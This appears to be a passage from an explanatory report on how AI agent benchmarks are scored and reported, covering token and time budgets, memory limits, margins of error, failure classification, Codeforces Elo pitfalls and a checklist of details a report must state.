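The bounds don't account for chance. With 100 problems, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so A's 5-point lead would be weak evidence that A is better even if neither model had timed out.

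### Curves and matched budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve across budgets instead of a single number, and comparing older and newer models over the same wide range of budgets. A buyer can then read the curve at the budget they would pay for, and a safety evaluator can read it at the largest budgets.

The curve also shows whether the test stopped too early. If y(B) is the score in per cent at the largest budget B, the final slope that McFadyen and colleagues checked is

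g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

in points per tenfold increase in budget. A model that scores 58% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million has a slope of 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6. That is well above their 1-point threshold for a flat curve, so 60% is only a lower bound.

The drawback is that someone has to pay for long runs before knowing whether they are worth it. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual maximum budget raised the score by only 0.3 points. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops reaching harder tasks. It also wants to forecast expensive results from cheaper runs, but still lists how to do so as an open question. The International Network also leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice, which matters most to small evaluators.

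Evaluators also disagree about what to put on the horizontal axis. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that token counts aren't comparable across models or providers. It proposes plotting success against the deadline on stated hardware, and reporting the dollar cost of each attempt and each verified success, including tool calls, machine time and answer checking. The unit can change the result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most accurate models for the tokens they used on three of eight benchmarks, but for their dollar cost on only one.

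The cheapest solution is to record the time, tokens and cost of every attempt, because evaluators can then plot scores from the same runs against any of the three. They would still need some runs at the shorter limits, because if a model adjusts its pace to the limit, its longer runs don't reliably show how it would score under a shorter one.

### A minimum for time and memory

It takes much less work to make sure that each task is possible within its limits. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues ran each task's grader and its reference solution, which is known to be correct. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what the solution and grader needed. For example, if they needed 10 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, the task would get at least 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes.

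Buchanan and colleagues considered adjusting each task's limits by testing many settings, but that would have required repeated runs and more subjective decisions. Their rule requires little more than running the reference solution, and anyone can check it.

However, the rule doesn't account for the time a model needs to find a solution. If a reference solution runs in one minute, a 90-second limit would satisfy the rule even if its author spent a day working it out. Timeouts were still common on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The rule prevents limits that make a task impossible, but evaluators still need to test whether a longer limit changes the results, as Buchanan and colleagues recommend.

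The repairs also changed scores enough that readers need to know which version of a benchmark an evaluator used. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, scores moved by up to 12 points between versions 2.0 and 2.1, and some combinations moved as many as three places in the ranking. The overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Much of the change came from corrected instructions and graders, not looser limits. For example, the average pass rate on a task that asked for a program valid in both C and Python rose from 5% to 80% after its tests were repaired.

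### Memory bands and the three-point rule

Anthropic recommends that each task specify a guaranteed amount of memory and processing power, along with a higher limit. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent crashes from brief spikes, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple, so evaluators have to test several and report the one they choose.

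One weakness of the "no more than chance would explain" criterion is that it is easier to meet with less testing. With only a few attempts, a 6-point difference could fall within the margin of error and pass. It would be stricter to set the largest acceptable difference in advance, such as 2 points, and run enough attempts to detect it, but this would also cost more.

Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until they know that the setups match, because scores varied by almost 2 points across moderate memory settings and ordinary sampling error adds 1 to 2 points. The warning is useful, but larger leads can be unreliable too. A score near 60% from a single pass through Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and Buchanan and colleagues traced most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses to the time limit.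 A 2-point lead can also be real if the evaluator matched the setups and ran enough attempts.

Matching the hardware may not be enough for a fair comparison, because an outside evaluator can't control how busy the provider's servers are. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't formally measured the effect. It suggests spreading runs over several days. The main drawback is the delay.

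### Deciding which failures to fix

When a crash or a badly formatted command causes a failure, the evaluator has to decide whether to count it. METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines for safety tests called a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task, "real" if it had no obvious fix, and a "tradeoff" if it was easy to fix on one task but only in a way that might cause trouble on others.

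When an agent runs out of budget, the failure can be spurious, a tradeoff or real, depending on the cause. If somebody set the wrong time limit, the failure is spurious. If the agent used up its tokens by checking every step carefully, it is a tradeoff, because telling the agent to check less might cause mistakes elsewhere. If the agent misjudged how many tokens different approaches would need, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low, the failure is real.

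Evaluators would correct spurious failures even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They would try to remove real failures using a separate set of practice tasks, but would count any that remained in the final test. They could treat tradeoffs either way.

This approach requires somebody to read every failed run, which would have meant 982 transcripts in Zhang and colleagues' test of slow web applications. It also relies on judgement, and METR warned that evaluators could make a model look less capable by excluding its successes as spurious. In a comparison between companies, a developer could also fix its own model's failures and leave a competitor's alone. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation.

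Keeping practice and test problems apart makes the final score less precise because it leaves fewer problems for the test. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's problems to adjust prompts and settings, and the rest for the final score. On a benchmark with 100 problems, that leaves at most 30 for the final score, and a score of 60% on 30 problems has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. For small benchmarks, it would probably be better to adjust prompts and settings on problems from another source.

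### What a Codeforces rating can hide

Codeforces ratings show what can go wrong when a report leaves out details of the test. A rating predicts how often one participant will do better than another. Someone rated rᵢ should beat someone rated rⱼ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Elo Lies* that DeepSeek-R1 was first reported to have an Elo rating of 2,029, and that a later report gave the same version 1,530. Between two different models, that 499-point gap would mean that the higher-rated one is expected to win about 95% of the time.

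To rate a model, an evaluator works out where it would have finished among the people who entered a contest, then finds the rating that predicts that position. The position depends on which problems the model solves, how many wrong programs it submits before each correct one, and how many minutes it takes.

Zheng and colleagues tested five models on eight contests, two from each of the site's four divisions. Each model wrote several programs per problem, so the evaluator had to choose what order to submit them in. Submitting the correct programs first instead of last raised Qwen3 235B's rating by 394 points in one contest. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average effect was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

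The choice of contests made a bigger difference. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2,070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, the easiest. Ratings also changed when Zheng and colleagues repeated the same contests with the same settings. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in one run, 1,503 in the next and 1,483 in the last, while Kimi K2 stayed within 29 points. In one hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points.

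These are mostly the largest differences the team found, so they don't show how much a rating usually changes. Zheng and colleagues also had language models write most of the test cases, and some incorrect programs may have passed. Smaller effects still matter for close comparisons. The smaller gpt-oss model with a tool was rated only 53 points above the larger one without it, and that gap is hard to interpret without knowing the contests, the submission order and the number of runs.

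Codeforces penalises slow solving, but the study didn't test different ways of counting a model's solving time. If an evaluator used the actual time, a model could rank higher just because it ran on a fast server. Readers can't tell whether this happened from a report that gives only the rating.

### What a report must state

Many benchmark papers leave out information that readers need. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of eight agent benchmark papers reported the cost of running the models. Seven described the harness only in part, and the original SWE-bench paper, which came out before harnesses were common, didn't describe one. The papers also usually omitted the token cap for each task and the date of the runs.

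Official guidance is voluntary and still developing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement, the US standards agency NIST invited comments from AI buyers and others on draft practices for running tests and reporting results. The International Network's document leaves harness design and other agent-specific problems to NIST's draft and other sources.

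For readers to be able to interpret a comparison, the report has to state:

- the question the comparison is meant to answer, and why the limits suit it;
- the exact model version, provider, reasoning effort and dates of the runs;
- the benchmark version and any problems the evaluator left out;
- the harness version, prompts, tools, internet access and feedback, including any differences between models;
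- every limit on time, tokens, turns, money, memory and processing power, and which of them the evaluator told the model about;
- the number of attempts per problem, the rule that turned them into a score, and the margin of error;
- how many attempts succeeded, gave a wrong answer, timed out, crashed or ended in a refusal, and how the evaluator scored each group;
- the time and tokens each model used, and the cost with the prices on that date.
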